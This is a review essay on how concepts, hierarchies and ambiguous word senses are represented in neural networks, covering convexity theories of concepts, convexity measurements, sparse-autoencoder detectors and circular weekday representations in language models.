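Few studies examine both hierarchies and word senses, because research on hierarchy usually simplifies ambiguity away. Park et al. pooled the senses of words such as "crane", while Nava and Wyart assigned each noun a single sense. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which compares human categories with those in language models, uses one vector per word but checks how many senses each word has in WordNet. Most have one or two, though "saw" has 28 and "running" has 52.

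*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (Regneri, Scheller and Laue, 2026) is an exception because it studies ambiguity and hierarchy in the same experiment. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which each made-up word replaced two real ones. "Structalade" replaced "structure" and "marmalade", making it an artificial homonym. "Papango" replaced "mango" and "papaya", making it an artificial general term for both fruits.

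The models' activations for words like "structalade" (structure or marmalade) came to reflect the meaning that fitted the context, while those for words like "papango" (papaya or mango) stayed general. This makes sense for a network that predicts the next word. The text around "structure" differs from the text around "marmalade", but a recipe continues in much the same way after "mango" as after "papaya", so distinguishing the two fruits would do little to improve the network's predictions.

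Regneri and colleagues built the homonyms from the least similar pairs of words and the general terms from the most similar pairs that shared a category, so the experiment cannot show whether the models treat is-a relations differently from other kinds of similarity. Testing similar pairs that don't share a category, such as a food and the tool used to prepare it, would help to answer that question.

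## Do concepts occupy convex regions?

In an influential theory of human concepts, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that a natural concept is a convex region, so anything lying between two examples of the concept is also an example. He applies the idea to language in general in *Applications of Convexity in Semantics for Natural Language* (2024). Other researchers have looked for such regions in the activations of neural networks. The activations for an ambiguous word such as "bank" can form separate clusters instead of filling a convex region. According to Gärdenfors's theory, this is because "bank" stands for two concepts.

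### Conceptual spaces

A conceptual space has a few perceptual dimensions, such as hue, pitch or temperature. Objects are points in this space, and the distance between two points reflects how different the objects seem. Dimensions that people cannot perceive separately form a domain. Colour is a domain, for example, because nobody can see a hue without also seeing some brightness.

A property such as *red* or *sweet* is a convex region in a single domain. A concept such as *apple* has a region in each of several domains, for example red in colour, round in shape and sweet in taste. As *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains, the concept also includes a weight for each domain's importance and information about how the domains correlate. Hierarchy comes from containment, so sky blue is a kind of blue if its region lies inside the region for blue.

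Gärdenfors's reasons for convexity include how people divide up colours and how easy convex regions are to learn, according to *The Conceptual VAE* (2022). Someone who has seen two shades of red can infer that the shades between them are red too, so a few varied examples determine much of the region.

Convexity may also help speakers agree on meanings. In *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, Warglien and Gärdenfors (2013) describe communication as a continuous mapping between the speakers' spaces. They look for a fixed point, one that the mapping leaves in place, which would be a shared meaning. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a point for any continuous mapping of a closed, bounded convex region into itself. The guarantee doesn't hold for a ring, which isn't convex, because rotating a ring can move every point.

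### Nearest prototypes

Another argument starts from prototypes. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a chicken, and they may classify things by comparing them with the most typical member of each category. If they choose the nearest prototype by ordinary distance, the resulting regions are always convex. A point $x$ is at least as close to prototype $p$ as to prototype $q$ exactly when

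$$\|x-p\|^2 \le \|x-q\|^2 \iff 2(q-p)^{\top}x \le \|q\|^2-\|p\|^2.$$

The second inequality is linear in $x$, so if two points satisfy it, every point between them does too. The region of $p$ consists of the points that satisfy one such inequality for each rival prototype, so it is convex.

### Hernández-Conde's objections

This proof depends on how we measure distance. Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, points out that other distances can produce regions that aren't convex. One example is city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension. Suppose the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (6, 4). The point (0, 8) is 8 from the first prototype and 10 from the second, and the point (4, 0) is 4 from the first and 6 from the second, so both are closer to the first. But their midpoint, (2, 4), is 6 from the first and 4 from the second, so the first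 prototype's region isn't convex.

Gärdenfors uses ordinary distance for dimensions that people perceive together. This is the $p=2$ case of $\left(\sum_i |x_i-y_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$, and $p=1$ gives city-block distance. Hernández-Conde cites an experiment in which the best value of $p$ for such dimensions was 1.7, which is far enough from 2 that regions can be non-convex.

Even with ordinary distance, regions may not be convex if people are more confident about some concepts than others. Suppose that the prototype for *dog* is at 0 on a line and the one for *fox* is at 3, and that someone has seen hundreds of dogs but only one fox. Hernández-Conde considers multiplying the distance to each prototype by $1+1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples seen. This doubles the distance to *fox* and barely changes the distance to *dog*. An animal at 4 then counts as a fox, because 2 × 1 is less than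 4, but an animal at 7 counts as a dog, because 2 × 4 is more than 7. The region for *dog* therefore has a gap.

With unweighted distances, prototypes guarantee that regions are star-shaped, a weaker property than convexity. A star-shaped region contains the line segment from each of its points to the prototype. Convexity also requires the region to contain the segments between all other pairs of its points. Hernández-Conde argues that star-shapedness is all we should expect from prototype theory.

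The remaining objections concern particular concepts. Apples can be red or green but not orange, which lies between these colours, so the colour region for *apple* isn't convex. Likewise, swans can be black or white but not the greys in between.

Gärdenfors (2019), in *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces*, replied that convexity is a prediction to test, not a necessary truth, so showing that it would fail under a different distance measure does not show that it fails for human concepts. He also denied that the thesis depends on prototypes, since *long* and *heavy* have no prototypes but still correspond to convex regions. On the swan example, he argued that colour does not determine whether a bird is a swan. If explorers found a yellow bird that was otherwise just like a swan, they would call it a swan.

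The reply about distances is convincing, but the one about swans depends heavily on the choice of dimensions. If a theorist can remove any domain in which a gap appears, the prediction becomes very hard to refute. The swan reply also works less clearly for apples, whose standard description includes a colour.

### Senses as separate concepts

The thesis is about concepts, not words, so ambiguous words are not counterexamples to it. The financial sense of "bank" should have one convex region and the river sense another. The region for the whole word is then the union of the two, which need not be convex.

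We need independent evidence that a word has several senses, though, or we could explain away any gap in a concept's region by splitting the concept. Dictionaries provide such evidence for "bank" by listing its unrelated meanings separately. But nobody thinks "apple" has separate red and green senses, so we can't explain a gap between red and green apples this way.

A neural network provides a stricter test in one respect, because its activations already have fixed dimensions and a researcher cannot leave out an inconvenient one.

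### Two ways to measure convexity

*On convex conceptual regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) tested the thesis on five kinds of data. The numbers below come from the preprint rather than the version *Nature Communications* published in 2025. Each network had first been trained without class labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of its input. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on its output without changing the network. They compared this version with a fine-tuned one, in which training on the labels also changed the network.

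| Data | Network | Classes | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 47% | 84% |
| Movement recorded at the wrist | ResNet | 4 levels of activity | 72% | 77% |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 spoken digits | 64% | 99.9% |
| Text | RoBERTa | 20 newsgroup topics | 60% | 69% |
| Images of blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 cell types | 85% | 94% |

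The Euclidean score closely follows the definition of convexity. The researchers take two activations from the same class in some layer and place evenly spaced points on the line segment between them. The remaining layers and the classifier then assign a class to each point. If nine of ten points receive the original class, the pair scores 90%. The class's score is the average over many pairs.

The graph score uses only the activations of real examples. It connects each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest route through these connections from one member of a class to another. The score for the pair is the share of activations between them on this route that belong to the class. Directly connected pairs score 100%, and pairs with no route between them score 0%. With random labels and $C$ equally large classes, the expected score is about $1/C$, which is 10% for the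 ten digits.

The graph and Euclidean scores can differ a lot. In a crescent-shaped class, many straight segments between examples leave the crescent, but a path through neighbouring examples can follow its curve, so the graph score may be high while the Euclidean score is low. Tětková and colleagues included the graph score because a network's activations may lie on a curved surface. The graph score is closer to a test of whether a class is connected than to a test of convexity in the strict sense.

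Euclidean convexity doesn't depend on the choice of inner product, because an invertible linear change of coordinates keeps straight segments straight. The right angles in the theory of Park et al. do depend on that choice. The graph score can also change when one dimension is stretched, because stretching can change which activations are nearest neighbours.

### Scores by layer

In the movement network, the Euclidean score rose from about 80% in the first layer measured to 100% in the last. After fine-tuning, it started higher. The graph score also rose from the first layer to the last but stayed below the Euclidean score. In the pretrained text network, the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half of the network, while the graph score stayed roughly the same throughout.

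Fine-tuning generally made the classes more convex. Its effect on other concepts depended on whether they were useful for the task. Fine-tuning the speech network to recognise digits raised the graph score for phonemes, the sounds that make up words, and lowered it for speaker identity. In the pretrained image network, the score for object classes rose from layer to layer, while the score for colours and textures peaked around the middle layers and then fell.

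Tětková and colleagues also compared each class's convexity before fine-tuning with the share of its examples that the network classified correctly afterwards. The first version of the preprint reports a correlation of 0.52 for the graph score across classes from all five kinds of data. The researchers warn that scores for different kinds of data are not directly comparable, so part of this correlation may reflect differences between datasets. The revised version, which uses different text and medical data, reports correlations of 0.22 and 0.24, which account for about 5 to 6% of the variance.

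*Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, describes the result as showing that models learn a specialist task better when their regions are more convex. The correlations are too weak to support that claim. Convexity also may not be the cause, since a class whose examples all look alike could be both more convex and easier to learn.

### Why the last layer scores 100%

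The Euclidean score of 100% in the last layer follows from how a linear classifier works, so it is not a discovery about the network. The classifier gives each class a score that is linear in the activation and chooses the class with the highest score. As with the prototypes, each class is chosen where a set of linear inequalities holds, and such a region is always convex. Converting the scores to probabilities with a softmax doesn't change which class is chosen. A linear probe's region is convex for the same reason, however the examples of the concept are arranged.

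In earlier layers, a concept's region need not be convex, because the layers that follow are nonlinear and can in principle pick out a region of any shape, even one in several pieces. The score of about 80% in the movement network's first layer is therefore informative, although the network had only four classes. High scores are less surprising near the end of a network, where little nonlinear computation remains.

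The guarantee for the last layer covers single classes but not broader categories that combine several classes. For example, suppose "dog" has the unembedding vector (1, 0), "trout" has (−1, 0) and "car" has (0, 1). The activation (2, 1) makes "dog" the most likely word, and (−2, 1) makes "trout" the most likely, but their midpoint, (0, 1), makes "car" the most likely. The activations that favour an animal word therefore do not form a convex region, even though those for "dog" and those for "trout" do. High convexity scores for individual classes are thus little evidence that a parent concept is convex.

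### Broad categories and human judgements

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, computed the graph score for broader categories in three families of image transformers (ViT, BEiT and data2vec). They used THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, which people had grouped into 27 categories.

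They also checked whether similarity between the networks' activations matches people's judgments of similarity. In an earlier experiment, people saw three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. For a network, the odd one out is the picture that remains after pairing the two whose activations have the highest cosine similarity. Guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time, and people agree with each other 67% of the time.

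| Network | Graph score, middle layer | Graph score, last layer | Graph score, last layer, fine-tuned | Agreement with people, last layer | Agreement with people, last layer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 40.9% | 56.5% | 72.5% | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| ViT large | 41.4% | 58.7% | 68.3% | 34.5% | 44.6% |
| BEiT base | 39.6% | 20.5% | 64.8% | 37.0% | 38.4% |
| BEiT large | 48.8% | 20.2% | 71.7% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
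| data2vec base | 37.2% | 40.2% | 66.3% | 41.2% | 33.7% |
| data2vec large | 52.2% | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41.8% | 35.3% |

The graph scores are above the 4% or so that random labels would give with 27 categories, so examples of a broad category tend to lie near each other. The scores are still far from 100%, even after fine-tuning on ImageNet's narrower classes. BEiT's score falls by almost half between the middle and last layers of the base network, and by more than half in the large one. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that this is because BEiT is pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of the input, which makes its later layers more like its early ones.

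Across the first half of the layers, convexity and agreement with people had a correlation of 0.91, but both rise with depth there, and any two quantities that do so will be correlated. In the second half, the correlation was 0.4 for pretrained networks and −0.54 for fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning raised the last layer's graph score by an average of 27 percentage points but agreement by only 0.6 points. A network can therefore group the members of a category together without its similarities moving much closer to people's judgments.

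Dorszewski and colleagues then fitted a linear transformation of the activations to people's choices. In the last layer of the pretrained networks, the transformation raised agreement with those choices by an average of 13.7 points and the graph score by 3.1 points. In the fine-tuned networks, it raised agreement by 14.1 points but lowered the graph score by 2.5. The graph score changed because the transformation changed which activations are nearest neighbours. The transformation cannot make a non-convex region convex unless it collapses a dimension.

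### Several clusters under one label

The four movement classes (sleep, sedentary behaviour, light activity and moderate-to-vigorous activity) merge 213 more specific labels. In the last layer, the classes' Euclidean score was 100%, but their graph score was lower. Tětková and colleagues suggest that a class may consist of several disconnected groups.

For example, a classifier might label everything above a horizontal line as light activity. Examples of cooking and shopping form two clusters above the line, far apart, and examples of sedentary behaviour lie just below the line between them. A straight segment from cooking to shopping stays above the line, so the Euclidean score is 100%. A route through nearest neighbours may pass through the sedentary examples, which lowers the graph score. The light-activity region is convex, but the examples do not fill it.

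The scores are even weaker evidence about ambiguous labels. ImageNet has separate classes for crane the bird and crane the machine, so an image network never has to treat them as one concept. The text experiments classified whole passages by topic or emotion and did not test the senses of individual words. If a single label covered both kinds of crane, each kind could still have its own convex region, with pictures of other birds and machines between them.

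## When must a concept be split into subconcepts?

If one label covered both kinds of crane, a single detector might be enough for it. The detector would have to cover both clusters without covering the pictures between them, and whether it can depends on where the other concepts lie and what shapes of region it can pick out. Zhang and colleagues proved exact conditions for this in ReLU sparse autoencoders, where each latent is a linear threshold.

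### Thresholds and convex hulls

A threshold fires on an activation $x$ when $w^{\top}x + b > 0$. Let $C$ be the set of activations that belong to the concept and $D$ all the others in the data. A single threshold can fire on everything in $C$ and nothing in $D$ exactly when

$$\mathrm{conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{conv}(D)} = \varnothing,$$

where conv stands for the convex hull. The bar adds limit points, which matter only for infinite sets. In other words, the concept's hull must not touch the hull of everything else.

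A threshold fires on a convex region, and the region where it doesn't fire is also convex. A threshold that separates $C$ from $D$ must therefore fire everywhere in the hull of $C$ and nowhere in the hull of $D$, which is impossible if the hulls share a point. If the hulls don't touch, we can find the closest pair of points, one in each hull, and draw the boundary halfway between them, perpendicular to the line that joins them.

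A conjunction is a group of thresholds that must all fire. It can do more, because each threshold has to exclude only some of the outside points. Zhang and colleagues proved that a finite conjunction can separate $C$ from $D$ exactly when

$$\mathrm{conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing.$$

The hull of $D$ no longer matters, only its individual points. Each point of $D$ that lies outside the hull of $C$ can have its own threshold, which fires on all of $C$ but not on that point. If a point of $D$ lies inside the hull of $C$, every threshold that fires on all of $C$ also fires on that point, so it can't be excluded.

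A concept that fails the single-threshold condition therefore doesn't always need to be split. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that the last layer of an image classifier can linearly separate tigers, zebras, lions and cows from one another without linearly separating striped animals from plain ones. Suppose tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The segment from tigers to zebras crosses the segment from lions to cows at the origin, so no single threshold can detect stripes. But $x - y$ is 0 for both striped animals, 2 for lions and −2 for cows, so two thresholds on $x - y$, at −1 and 1, are enough to detect stripes.

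### "Bank" on a line

Ambiguous words can fail both conditions. Suppose a layer has only one dimension, with the financial sense of "bank" at −2, the river sense at 2, and the unrelated word "spoon" at 0.

| Concept | Its hull | Hull of everything else | One threshold | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank", financial | −2 | 0 to 2 | $x < -1$ | $x < -1$ |
| "bank", river | 2 | −2 to 0 | $x > 1$ | $x > 1$ |
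| "spoon" | 0 | −2 to 2 | impossible | $x > -1$ and $x < 1$ |
| "bank", both senses | −2 to 2 | 0 | impossible | impossible |

In the last row, "spoon" lies between the two senses, so every threshold that fires on both senses also fires on "spoon". Combining several thresholds therefore doesn't help, but splitting the concept into two subconcepts does, with one threshold for each.

The split becomes unnecessary if we add $x^2$ as a second coordinate. The two senses move to (−2, 4) and (2, 4) while "spoon" stays at (0, 0), so the single threshold $x^2 > 2$ detects "bank". A network can compute a similar coordinate, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$, which is 1 for both senses and 0 for "spoon". "Bank" could therefore need two thresholds in one layer and only one in the next. The new coordinate has to be nonlinear in $x$, because an invertible linear change of coordinates would leave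 "spoon" in the convex hull of the two senses.

Whether "bank" is one concept or two in a network depends on the layer and the type of detector, and the answer can differ from the dictionary's. If no other activations lay between those for the two senses, one threshold or conjunction could cover both, even though their meanings are unrelated. A category with a single meaning can also need splitting, as *animal* does if the activations for "car" lie between those for "dog" and those for "trout".

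### The error that remains

Real concepts overlap, so a researcher usually has to accept some errors. Zhang and colleagues also asked how closely a conjunction can match a concept that it can't separate perfectly. Since a conjunction always picks out a convex region, its error can't fall below

$$e_{\min} = \inf_{K\ \text{convex}} P(C \,\triangle\, K),$$

where $C \,\triangle\, K$ contains the points that are in $C$ or in the region $K$ but not in both. They proved that finite conjunctions can get as close to this minimum as we like. The minimum is zero only if the concept is convex apart from a set with probability zero.

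The best convex region for a concept can be smaller than the concept's hull. Suppose that 40% of the activations are for the financial sense of "bank" and lie at −2, 10% are for the river sense and lie at 2, and 50% are for "spoon" and lie at 0. A convex region that covers both senses of "bank" also covers "spoon", so its error is 50%. A region that covers only the financial sense has an error of 10%, which is the minimum. This detector misses every river bank, yet it has a precision of 100%, a recall of 80% and an F1 score of 0.89. A detector for an ambiguous word can therefore have a high F1 score and still miss a rare sense completely.

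If a concept is convex but has a curved boundary, more thresholds do help, since each adds one flat side to the approximation. For a smooth, rounded region in $r$ dimensions, the bound on the remaining error is proportional to $m^{-2/(r-1)}$, where $m$ is the number of thresholds. In two dimensions, doubling the number of thresholds divides the bound by four. In 16 dimensions, halving the bound takes about 181 times as many thresholds.

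The probabilities in this calculation can also cover parts of the space that contain no data. Including them makes the test stricter, because a threshold that separates all known examples may also fire across a huge empty region where future inputs could appear.

### Too many dimensions to fail

The conditions are almost too easy to meet in a space with thousands of dimensions. For example, if we add a second dimension to the line and move "spoon" from (0, 0) to (0, 0.01), the hull of "bank" no longer contains it, and the threshold $y < 0.005$ perfectly separates "bank" from "spoon". But if the second coordinate is noise, the threshold won't generalize to new examples.

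We should expect this from a small sample. In $n$ dimensions, a linear threshold can separate any $n+1$ points under any labelling, as long as the points have no special alignment (such as three on a line). In a 4,096-dimensional layer, a threshold can therefore perfectly separate 4,097 examples with random labels. By Thomas Cover's theorem, the chance of perfect separation with random labels is still one half at 8,194 examples. A few hundred sentences containing "bank" will almost always meet the single-threshold condition, however many senses the word has.

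Like any probe, a probe for an ambiguous word should be judged only by its score on held-out examples. These examples should cover every sense of the word, including rare ones, and the unrelated words most likely to lie between the senses.

### A surrounded concept

Zhang and colleagues tested conjunctions of latents on artificial two-dimensional data with eight clusters of points, each a concept. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16 latents and ranked the latents by how well each alone detected a given concept. They then required the best $N$ to be active together. The table gives the results for a ReLU autoencoder with about nine active latents per input.

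| Concept | F1 with one latent | F1 with several latents |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster surrounded by others | 0.405 | 0.887 (seven latents) |
| Cluster at the edge | 0.475 | 0.996 (three latents) |

The surrounded cluster resembles "spoon" but has neighbours on all sides, so we would expect it to need several thresholds. The cluster at the edge needs only one in principle, and in another autoencoder a single latent detected it perfectly. The number of latents a concept needs can therefore depend on how training happened to turn out, as well as on the geometry. The theorems prove only that suitable thresholds exist. These scores are also the best of ten training runs.

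Gains were smaller on real data. For photographs of tench (a fish), a conjunction of five latents raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. For sentences from one-star reviews, a conjunction of three raised it from 0.541 to 0.590. Each added latent excludes some wrong examples but also some right ones, so larger conjunctions eventually do worse. Better combinations may exist, because the researchers added latents in order of their individual scores. A latent whose threshold performs poorly alone can still bound the region on a side that the others leave open.

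Finding them by trial and error would be risky because sixteen latents form 26,332 conjunctions of up to seven latents, and some will fit a small sample by chance.

### Finding subconcepts without labels

Splitting "bank" is easy when a dictionary lists its senses. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, propose a method called Concept Splitting for cases in which nobody has labelled the subconcepts. It starts from a concept embedding model, an image classifier that has to make its decision through named concepts. For a concept such as "contains vegetables", the model computes a vector $c^{+}$ for its presence, a vector $c^{-}$ for its absence and a probability $p$, and combines them into

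$$c = p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-}.$$

A linear layer then uses the combined vectors of all the concepts to predict the final label, such as the recipe that the ingredients in a picture are for.

To split a concept, the researchers run the trained model on its training images and record $c$ for each one. They divide the images by whether the model predicts that the concept is present, and train a separate sparse autoencoder on each group. Each latent is a candidate subconcept, and the researchers give a new label to the images that activate it. For "contains vegetables", one latent might respond to onions and another to carrots.

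The final step is to train a new, hierarchical model on the original labels and the new ones. In this model, a concept's vector is a weighted sum of its subconcepts' vectors. The concept's probability depends on the average of two estimates: the highest probability among the subconcepts that imply it, and a similar estimate from the subconcepts that rule it out. This is close to an "or", in that a picture contains vegetables if it contains onions, carrots, or peppers.

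Hill and colleagues checked the results against detailed labels withheld from the original model. They evaluated each subconcept by its ROC-AUC, the chance that a random image with the property gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The baseline was a hierarchical model with the same architecture but without the new labels.

| Images | Example of a parent | Example of a subconcept | Without the new labels | With the new labels |
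|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits | first digit above 3 | first digit is 6 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Coloured shapes | polygon | square | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Birds | light-coloured breast | white breast | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Animals | patterned | stripes | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Computer-generated kitchens | contains vegetables | contains onions | 0.75 | 0.88 |

For each withheld label, the researchers searched an autoencoder's 12,288 latents for the one that best matched it on the training images. They dropped the label if the match was below 0.7 and scored the rest on new images. These scores show that useful subconcepts are among the latents, but not that someone without the withheld labels could easily find them.

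The sixth dataset, ImageNet, provides a test without such labels. The parents were 55 general WordNet entries, such as *plant* and *vehicle*. An image-and-text model called CLIP chose a name for each subconcept from 20,000 common words, and twenty volunteers, mostly students, colleagues, friends and relatives of the researchers, judged the names. They considered the subconcept an example of its parent 61% of the time and the same as its parent 7% of the time. For randomly chosen words, these two answers together made up 4%. The volunteers agreed that an image showed the named subconcept 55% of the time, against 1% for random images. Random images are a weak control, because most don't contain the parent. Images of other vehicles would be a better test of a subconcept such as "ships".

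The hierarchical models were at most two percentage points less accurate at the final task than the original ones. Correcting their subconcept predictions by hand tended to improve the final answers, although for some subconcepts it made no difference or made them slightly worse.

Hill and colleagues also tried clustering instead of sparse autoencoders. They took the vectors from two models built on different image networks, kept the images on which both models agreed about the parent, and searched for groups that were distinct in both. They tried a range of group numbers and kept the one that gave the clearest separation. Clustering did better than sparse autoencoders on birds (0.90 against 0.85) and slightly worse on kitchens (0.86 against 0.88), but the repeated clustering took more computation. More importantly, each image can belong to only one cluster, while it can activate many latents.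 Clusters therefore suit the two senses of "bank", which rarely occur in a single use of the word, better than they suit vegetables, since one kitchen can contain both onions and carrots.

None of the parent concepts in these experiments needed splitting in the sense of the theorems. The original models already recognised them with an average ROC-AUC between 0.92 and 1.00. Concept Splitting makes the explanations more detailed, but it doesn't test whether a single detector would have been enough.

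### One detector for several pieces

A researcher who wants to keep "bank" as one concept can use a detector whose region isn't convex. The most direct choice is an "or" over thresholds, which fires if $x < -1$ or $x > 1$. An "or" over conjunctions of thresholds is more powerful. It can separate any two finite sets of activations with no point in common, because we can put a small box around each example of the concept. But it could just as easily combine cats with cars, so its success on known examples is no evidence that the pieces belong together.

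Curved boundaries have similar strengths and weaknesses. Crabbé and van der Schaar measure how close an activation $h$ is to the examples and counterexamples of a concept, using a function $\kappa$ that is large for nearby points:

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(h, h_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(h, h_i^{-}).$$

With the kernel $\kappa(h,h') = e^{-(h-h')^2}$, the score on the line is 0.48 at both senses of "bank" and −0.98 at "spoon". The score is positive below about −1.17 and above about 1.17, so the positive region has two pieces, one for each sense. In practice, the classifier is a support vector machine with the same kind of kernel, which needs only some of the examples to compute the score.

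Crabbé and van der Schaar tested a curved concept detector on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, using 200 examples and 200 counterexamples per concept. On held-out data, it was substantially more accurate than a linear detector, especially in the deepest layers. They explain this with Cover's theorem, arguing that linear separation is hardest in the deepest layers because those layers have the fewest dimensions. This argument explains why a linear detector might fail to fit its training examples there, but it doesn't explain how accurate either detector is on new examples.

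They also computed the share of each class that falls inside a concept's region, such as the share of crows in the region for yellow wings. Its correlation with the true share was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. The standard score from linear concept vectors had correlations of 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. But that score measures how often a small step along the concept vector would make the class more likely, which is a different quantity. Counting the examples on the positive side of the linear boundary would be a fairer comparison.

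A curved boundary isn't always necessary. In a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, Crabbé and van der Schaar used linear boundaries to detect five standard tumour grades that weren't among the network's inputs, and reached 90 to 100% accuracy on held-out patients. A curved region also has practical drawbacks. It gives no single direction to add to an activation, and it depends on distances, so stretching one dimension can change the result.

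Top-K sparse autoencoders can produce regions in several pieces without any curved functions, because a latent is active only if its score is among the $k$ highest. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three latents and $k = 2$ that happens to fit "bank" exactly:

| Position | Latent A, score 1 | Latent B, score $x + 2$ | Latent C, score $2 - x$ | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (financial) | 1 | 0 | 4 | A and C |
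| 0 ("spoon") | 1 | 2 | 2 | B and C |
| 2 (river) | 1 | 4 | 0 | A and B |

Latent A always has the same score, but it is active for both senses of "bank" and inactive for "spoon". Its competitors' scores alone determine when it is active, so its weights contain no information about "bank". This may help explain why a single Top-K latent was the best detector from either type of autoencoder for 12 of the 15 real-world concepts that Zhang and colleagues tested. Among the ReLU detectors, a conjunction was best for 13 of the 15.

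### Days of the week

Some concepts are easy to split into parts, but splitting them loses information about how the parts are related. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in calendar order around a circle. No corner of a seven-sided polygon lies in the convex hull of the others, so one linear threshold can detect any single day, and a conjunction of thresholds can detect any group of days. Seven subconcepts, one for each day, would therefore describe the days correctly but leave out their order.

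The order of the days matters for questions such as "Two days from Monday is". On a circle, adding two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. With seven unrelated detectors, a model would need a separate rule for each combination of a day and a number. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. To test whether these models use the circle, Engels and colleagues moved the activation at the day's name to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

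Their paper also proposes a criterion for when a multi-dimensional representation has natural parts. A representation is reducible if rotating and shifting the coordinates can divide it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. The senses of "bank" would also be reducible if each had its own direction. The circle of days is at least approximately irreducible, because knowing one coordinate restricts the other and most days need both. The criterion is purely statistical, and real data satisfy it only to a degree. The paper reports few other interpretable examples of irreducible representations, so it is unclear how many concepts have them.

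Sparse autoencoders tend to split such shapes into pieces. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls a curved, low-dimensional arrangement of a concept's values a "manifold". An autoencoder could capture a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that are all active for every value and whose vectors span the space the manifold occupies. It could also use many latents that each respond to one stretch of the manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B, five types of autoencoder fell between these two, using more latents than the manifold has dimensions, with partly overlapping ranges. The paper calls this dilution.

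For the days of the week, latents specialised in individual days. Top-K autoencoders divided the space among the days by angle, and standard ones by straight lines. This agrees with *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), which uses each design's activation function to derive the shapes of concept it can detect. For calendar years, many autoencoders had latents for the last digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. Each latent has a meaning, but none shows that the years form a continuous sequence. Increasing just one of them can also push the activation off the curve that the years form, to a point no real input would produce.

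Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of latents. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents whose vectors point in similar directions, but this worked poorly for the colours, days and temperatures in Bhalla and colleagues' study. Latents that cover different parts of one manifold can have dissimilar vectors. Grouping latents by whether they tend to be active together or are rarely active together recovered the groups more clearly, although the comparison used only three latents per concept.

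The days of the week may be a poor example of a continuous concept, though. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday on the circle and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, as if the circle recorded time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

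Other tests also found no intermediate values between the days. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation around the circle at layer 2, the model's output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days. Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation closer to the centre of the circle instead of placing it between the two days. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters once the researchers had subtracted the shift that the preceding words cause equally for every day.

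These results make splitting weekdays into seven subconcepts more reasonable than the circle suggests, provided that the description keeps the days in order. They may not apply to concepts with real intermediate values, because Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays and left continuous concepts such as colour for future work. Bhalla and colleagues also found curved arrangements for colour and temperature, and dividing these concepts into a few subconcepts could discard differences that the model uses.

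## How do sparse autoencoders break up a hierarchy?

A sparse autoencoder can give each weekday its own latent without conflict because the days are mutually exclusive. But the levels of a hierarchy overlap: every dog is an animal, so latents for *dog* and *animal* should both be active on "dog". Training often doesn't produce this result. A larger dictionary may replace the broad latent with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but is inactive on some of its own examples because a narrower latent is active on them instead.

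### Two latents for one letter

As a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows, a latent for mathematics might be replaced by separate latents for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) credits researchers at Anthropic (2023) with the first description of this effect, called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found a simpler case in an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a successor to the model that Park et al. studied. One latent was active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L".

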